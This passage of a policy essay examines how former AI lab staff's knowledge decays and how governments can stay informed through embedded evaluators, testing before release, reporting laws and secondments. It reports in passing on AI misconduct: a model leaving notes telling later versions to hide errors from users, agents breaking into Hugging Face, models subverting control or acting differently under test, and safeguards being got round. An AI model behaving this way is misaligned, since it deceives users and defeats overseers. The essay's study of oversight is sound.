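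The length of the clause is therefore some evidence of how long the knowledge would help a competitor, but an employer may also want a long clause to discourage people from leaving. Six months is also the most common length in Britain across all kinds of organisation, according to Mondaq, so the shorter DeepMind clauses may just follow custom. Employers in other industries think their secrets last longer. Portfolio managers at top hedge funds may have to wait from 18 months to two years, and analysts up to a year, according to Newsbeast's *Βρετανία*, a Greek report based on the Financial Times. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which voids nearly all such clauses, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

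As Fortune described them, DeepMind's clauses concern rival firms, so a government agency could probably hire a researcher while competitors could not. This advantage may shrink, because the British prime minister announced plans in October 2026 to restrict non-competes. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) found no decision yet on a ban, a cap or a salary threshold, and the government has promised a detailed position in early 2027. If researchers can move between labs without a pause, secrets will probably spread faster.

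For comparison, the economist Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, published in 1985, found that rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed working of a new product or process within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations and found much longer times, with science taking 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another and technology taking 4.8. Citations show when a firm used an idea in its own work, which is usually long after it heard about the idea.

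If Mansfield's respondents were right, secrets in AI leak several times faster than industrial secrets did in the 1980s, although the two figures measure different things. One reason may be that anyone can question a chatbot on the day it comes out, whereas a chemical process stays inside a factory. Staff moving between companies must also contribute. The data company Zeki, whose figures Nolan reports, found that Anthropic had taken a quarter of DeepMind's departing researchers and engineers over the previous year, Meta about a fifth and OpenAI about a seventh. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes frontier AI as a single connected ecosystem that recruits from one small pool. It also notes that Apple is suing OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information out of job candidates. OpenAI employs more than 400 former Apple staff.

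### Component by component

Private facts stay useful for months at most. A former OpenAI employee who left in early September 2026 would have known GPT-6 Astra well, but by mid-November the company was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. Facts about how a model misbehaved in training may stay useful a little longer than facts about its abilities, because a lab often reuses a model's training methods for its successor, and some of the faults may carry over. This is a guess that only the lab could confirm.

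**Recipes** go out of date more slowly, because labs rarely replace everything. A team that changes its post-training may keep its old software for cleaning data. But recipes vary widely, even inside one company. After allowing for a model's developer, date and training compute, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the range used compute 41 times more efficiently than models near the bottom. An engineer who knows one model's recipe may therefore know little about another model the company trained at the same time, let alone one it trained a year after she left.

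**Craft** lasts longest. When SmolLM3's loss curve became noisy, the Hugging Face engineers found the fault because they remembered a similar bug from a few years earlier. Changing one thing at a time will still be good practice after all of today's recipes have been replaced. Some craft does become redundant when software takes over a job that used to need a team. According to Axios, some researchers think the time in which their expertise earns a premium is running short, because they expect AI systems to automate more of the work of building new models.

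Organisational knowledge can stay accurate for years and then become wrong in a day. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An employee who left in January and told a minister in March that the company had committed to pausing would have been wrong.

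That mistake was easy to correct because Anthropic published the new policy. Changes in who holds power are harder to follow. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over its operations. A former manager may have known which argument would persuade Hassabis to delay a release, but she doesn't know what would persuade Kavukcuoglu and can't find out from public documents.

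Insider knowledge goes stale as a company grows, even if nobody resigns. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. At those rates, at least 60% of Anthropic's technical staff would have joined after someone who left 12 months ago, compared with 49% at OpenAI and 21% at DeepMind. New employees learn some of the old habits from their colleagues, but a company where most people have been there less than a year is unlikely to work as it did before.

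### An illustration with half-lives

The differences are easier to see with numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that private facts have a half-life of three months, recipes 12 months and craft 36 months. A half-life is the time after which half of something is left, so the share remaining after t months is

2^(−t / half-life)

| Component | Assumed half-life | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 36 months |
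|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts | 3 months | 25% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| Recipes | 12 months | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| Craft | 36 months | 89% | 79% | 50% |

The fast routes into the American government take three to six months. On these assumptions, a researcher who took six months would arrive with a quarter of her private facts still current, along with most of her recipes and nearly all of her craft. If ethics rules then kept her away from her old employer's models until a year after she left, only 6% of her private facts would still be current when she started work on them. Alumni will therefore be more useful to the government for running good tests than for news of unreleased models, most of which will be out of date.

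Paul Christiano joined the US institute a little over three years after leaving OpenAI. By the table's estimates, about half of his craft and an eighth of his recipes would still have been current. The estimate for recipes may be too high, since he left before ChatGPT existed. The estimate for craft is probably too low, because he had spent most of the interval doing research at a non-profit that also tested GPT-4.

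The three half-lives are not measurements. Doubling the half-life of private facts to six months would leave 50% after six months and 25% after 12, which is better for hiring, although craft would still last much longer than the rest. The table also treats all items of knowledge as equally important. The eighth of a recipe that survives for three years might be a general principle that matters more than everything lost, or a detail already in the textbooks.

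A more serious problem is that the curve is smooth, while much technical progress comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) broke down the efficiency gains from the innovations it tested, at 2023 levels of compute. Replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, with transformers, which look at many tokens together, accounted for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the change after 2022 in the balance between model size and training data. For building frontier models, most of an expert's skill in tuning LSTMs lost its value when the field switched to transformers, rather than declining a few per cent at a time.

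Suppose instead, then, that craft keeps its full value until a change of method wipes it out, and that there is a 20% chance of such a change each year. The chance that none happens in three years is

0.8^3 ≈ 0.51

This is almost exactly the table's figure for craft after 36 months, but it means something different. If skill fades smoothly, every engineer who left three years ago still has half of hers. If a single change wipes it out all at once, there is an even chance that they all still have their full skill and an even chance that none of them has any. Hiring ten of them would not spread the risk, since the same change would have affected them all.

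Insider knowledge probably loses only part of its value as methods change. The growth of reinforcement learning after September 2024 made older expertise in pretraining less valuable, but labs still pretrain their models. A technique in GPT-6 Astra that reportedly makes the model reveal less of its thinking could cause a sharper break. If it spreads, evaluators' skill at reading written reasoning will lose much of its value, both for people still working at the labs and for those who left.

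### What slows the decay

The lead-time calculation assumed that people who leave a company lose touch, but few do. Friends who are still inside can keep a former employee up to date on frontier work. Because people and information move between companies, those friends can also tell her about companies other than their own. Buck says he often gets great gossip about one AI company from friends at another. A person who left DeepMind in 2025 may by now have former colleagues at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and so may hear about more companies than she did as an employee.

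Lab staff are guarded even with friends outside the labs, though, and gossip spreads news better than it spreads methods. Gossip could also dry up when it is most needed, as Buck expects to happen in an intelligence explosion.

Hands-on skill depends more on practice than on contacts. A former lab engineer can stay skilled at testing by working with open-weight models, since the best of them are only about four months behind on average and so not much weaker than the ones she used to test. In hacking the gap is six to seven months, which makes practice on them less useful. Training is harder to practise outside a lab. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that all the innovations it tested together made training only about eight times more efficient at a very small scale, while an outside estimate puts the field's gains over ten years at a factor of 22,000. Many improvements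 therefore show up only in large runs, and an engineer who practises on small models may never see the effects that matter most at a lab.

Some of the people best placed to keep their technical knowledge current are those who leave AI labs to start companies. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues in August 2026 to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, had already founded another. Founders like these are likely to go on training models, but their companies also give them a new financial interest in government decisions, so they are no longer independent advisers.

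### Confident and out of date

Outdated advice can do more damage than no advice, because an official without an adviser usually knows that she lacks the information. Suppose a department is deciding how often a person must check an AI agent's work. An adviser who left a lab a year ago remembers that the best models could manage tasks of about two hours. If that length has doubled every four months since then, the current figure is 16 hours. Without him, the department would have had to look up a recent estimate or ask for a test, but it may now see no need to.

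If a former insider's memory is right half the time and a fresh test is right nine times in ten, a department gets worse answers by consulting him instead of testing. It benefits from asking him to help design the test, because that relies on his skills, which have lasted, rather than his outdated facts.

Stale knowledge about safety can lead an adviser to overstate or understate a risk. A former safety researcher may warn officials about a flaw that her old lab has since fixed, and urge them to spend limited testing time on it. Or she may reassure them about a safeguard that worked on the models she knew but that newer models can get around. Both kinds of advice seem expert, and an official who lacks technical literacy has no good way to tell them from advice that is still correct.

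Titles make this worse because "former OpenAI researcher" is accurate for life, so a witness who left in 2021 and one who left last month can both use it before a committee. It is hard to find former employees who have said publicly that their inside knowledge is out of date. People who advise as former insiders have little reason to say so, and many may not know which of their beliefs are outdated, since nobody tells a former employee when her old team changes its methods.

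An honest former employee of an AI company can still explain which parts of her knowledge are likely to be out of date. An engineer who has trained several generations of models has seen her own assumptions fail and can say which ones usually fail first. She might tell an official that the data mixture she remembers has almost certainly changed, that her account of how the company handles a failed safety test was accurate in March 2025, and that a test run on too few attempts is still unreliable.

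## Ways for government to keep its knowledge current

A former lab engineer may know which of her facts are out of date, but she can't replace them from outside the lab. A government that wants current knowledge therefore needs continuing sources of it. Outside evaluators can work inside the labs, government staff can test models before release, the law can require companies to report, and people can move between the labs and government for short periods. These channels provide different parts of insider knowledge. Some inform officials directly, while others inform an intermediary who may not be free to share what he learns.

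### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

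Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter a good deal, because if Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's reasoning, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6 Astra, METR might notice the effect without being able to examine the cause.

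Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

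Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms followed hard bargaining. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

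METR's first major report under the new terms, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, gives the main estimate that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

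The few people this arrangement makes well informed work for METR. An official who reads the report learns what METR concluded but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic explained the redactions by citing rival developers, which is a weak reason to withhold the same evidence from a government agency that can protect secrets. A law could require companies to send the full version to CAISI or UK AISI.

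Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, so what they learn stays in government.

Critics also doubt that the team is big enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement in the same article and hoped other developers would copy it.

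The November report gives some idea of what six people could do. By Bot Mutiny's account, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, starting two months before the announcement, and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work on a single question. Six people working full time could answer about ten questions of that size in a year. If METR chose the questions well, they might cover Anthropic's most important safety claims. The team would still miss problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

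### OpenAI's four agreements

Outside testers used to work under much tighter terms. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required them to get written approval before publishing and treated an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then most private facts would be useless to an official. The approval rule still applied in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

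On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it is | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Group that tests whether models scheme against their developers | Find out whether models try to subvert control, and whether safeguards would notice |
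| Goodfire | Company that builds tools for examining the inside of a model | Monitor training runs and help to fix unwanted behaviour |
| METR | Non-profit that tests frontier models | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Non-profit research lab | Review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after post-training |

Access varies from one assessor to another. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks of access, from early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and selected internal tests. If they ask for more, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves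 which Transluce staff take part.

Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish any results about internal-only models, the ones outsiders know least about. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the published terms, no government will receive the findings about internal-only models.

Apollo has longer, with six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things it will check:

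- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control
- whether tests can provoke them to do so
- whether it happens during internal use
- whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice

According to *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

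Apollo's conversations with employees come with a stricter condition. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms restrict organisational knowledge most, because people usually pass it on in conversation. For example, an engineer might mention that her team never expects a failed test to delay a launch, and there may be no document to prove it.

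Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he thinks the terms clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

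A footnote to OpenAI's announcement also supports the critics. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI concedes there that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the quotation comes from OpenAI. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't say where he made the remark. If the remark is accurate, Apollo may be unable to answer some of its four questions.

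Even so, the terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face investigation that summer. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers at first got two days on site, which eventually became six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR can now examine saved versions of a model from different points in its training and records of what OpenAI's monitors flagged, neither of which is available to a tester who receives only the finished model.

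### The October dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says a manager told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property.

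OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a note, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

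OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. The two accounts could be partly compatible if the company and its researchers disagreed about what an employee may tell an evaluator. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers warned that their firing was already frightening former colleagues. The firing would have this effect whichever side was right, because colleagues who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will say less than they are allowed to.

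Employees on an approved list know they are allowed to talk, but the company draws up the list, and the person with the most worrying story may not be on it. California's frontier AI law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or company managers. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, but legislators could add them.

### Testing before release

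Government staff learn about a model when CAISI or UK AISI tests it before release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the two bodies' first joint test, in November 2024, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The updated model solved 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. It did worse than human experts on biology questions, but beat them on some when given specialist software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

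Testers learn private facts about what a model can do, usually shortly before the public does, and they get better at testing. At the recent pace of flagship releases, a body that tested every leading company's models would update these facts every few weeks.

The tests show little about how a company trained a model or decides whether to release it, and testers don't always see the version the company releases. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with that model's safeguards, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly test the final set-up, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

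Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model come too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers embedded evaluation, but there is evidence for it. UA.News cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions telling later versions of itself to hide errors from users. An evaluator with the training records can look for such notes instead of having to get the finished model to write one.

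Government testers could learn more if companies also let them review internal testing methods. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it tried to estimate the worst harm a malicious user could do by training them further. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work. OpenAI instead shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. An agency that regularly did such reviews would see parts of the company's testing process and could ask the staff who designed it to explain their choices.

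### What companies must report

California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which keep officials only roughly up to date. Information that emerges at a random point in the quarter is six weeks old on average when the next summary is due. Developers have less time to report incidents, normally 15 days in California and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.

A report can be the best channel for private facts because it goes straight to an official and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. It could also include recipes if a law required them. But the company writes the summary, and summarising can leave out the doubts an official most needs to know about.

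Anthropic's August risk report shows how this happens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence wasn't false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the internal assessment itself.

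Written reports also leave out what their writers take for granted, as the laser builders' descriptions of their machines did. Few companies will write down that a safety team objected and was overruled. Officials who can only read the reports can't ask about these omissions, so California's summaries would be more useful if the state could send a technically literate person to question the staff who prepared them.

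A state that sues an AI company can demand documents and question employees under oath. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit takes months or years, and most of what the state learns will be about the company's past behavior.

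### Borrowing people

Under a secondment, an organisation lends someone to government for a fixed period, often six months or a year. They arrive with up-to-date practical skills and current knowledge of how their employer works. When they leave, someone else can bring newer knowledge than a permanent hire could.

American agencies can't borrow staff from companies in this way, so CAISI couldn't bring in someone from OpenAI, but it could borrow someone from METR or Transluce who had just spent months inside a lab. That person would know a good deal about what training records look like and which questions labs answer directly. They would still have to keep their confidentiality promises, so CAISI would gain their judgement and skill but little private information.

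Officials could also work temporarily inside AI companies. A CAISI tester who joined METR's team at Anthropic for three months, for example, would learn firsthand and bring that knowledge back to her agency, as a bank examiner does. Anthropic would have to agree, and might fear that its secrets would reach other companies or become public through a request for government records. A fixed term, a duty of secrecy and a bar on joining a rival lab soon afterwards would address most of those concerns.

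With a reserve corps, the government would recruit specialists who keep their ordinary jobs, clear them in advance to see secret material, and call them up in an emergency. It could respond quickly because the hiring and clearance would already be done. Reservists who still worked at a lab would have all four components of insider knowledge, completely up to date.

Reservists who work for AI labs would also have conflicts of interest. If OpenAI's agents broke into a computer system, a reservist from OpenAI would be investigating her own colleagues, and one from Anthropic would be reading a competitor's files. Reservists from universities and non-profits would have fewer conflicts but less current knowledge. The government might ask lab staff to explain how such agents usually fail, and have others handle the evidence. Regular exercises would show whether this division works and keep officials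 in touch with specialists, so that the government also learns from the reserve between emergencies.

### Capture through information

People usually worry that companies will capture a regulator with money or the promise of a job, but an agency can also be captured by relying on a company for information. If everything it learns about a lab comes from that lab, it will tend to study the risks the lab has chosen to measure and describe them in the lab's terms, even if everyone involved acts honestly.

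Some of the embedded arrangements carry that risk. Experts quoted by Reuters, via NDTV, are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI also approves individual assessors and selects which employees Apollo can speak to. Assessors who hope for deeper access in a second round have a reason to be agreeable in the first, although Apollo reportedly complained and Transluce was frank about its limits, which suggests that this hasn't silenced them. Goodfire's position is more delicate. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI.

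The companies have adopted some safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods. Governments could go further by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on the labs, so that evaluators would not lose the next contract over a harsh report. They could let evaluators interview any employee in private. They could also keep testing released and open-weight models, which requires no company's permission and gives the agency its own results to compare with the company's account.

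Each safeguard means giving up some knowledge. If a secondee may not work on her home company, the agency can't use most of what she knows about how that company makes decisions. Evaluators who move to a different lab every six months are less likely to grow too close to the staff, but they leave just as they begin to understand the lab. It seems sensible to make the safeguards strictest where someone's judgement decides whether a model is safe enough, and looser where the agency only wants to learn.

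The table compares the channels. The entries are judgements based on the terms described above, and they assume that a company cooperates as much as it has promised.

| Channel | Recipes | Craft | Private facts | Organisational knowledge | How often it renews | Who ends up knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some | In testing | Many, within the agreed scope | Some, if staff can talk | Continuously during the contract | The evaluators; officials and the public get a redacted report |
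| Government testing before release | Few | In testing | What a model can do | Little | At each major release | The agency's testers |
| Reporting duties | Only if the law asks | None | Those the company includes | Formal procedures | Every quarter and after incidents | The office that receives the report |
| Secondment into government | Some, mostly confidential | Yes | Some, mostly confidential | Yes, about places the person has worked | With each new arrival | The secondee, and colleagues in part |
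| Official on rotation with embedded evaluators | Some | In testing | Many, within the agreed scope | Some, if staff can talk | With each rotation | The official |
| Reserve corps | Yes, if members still work at labs | Yes | Yes, if members still work at labs | Yes, about their own employers | When the government calls it up, or at exercises | The emergency team |
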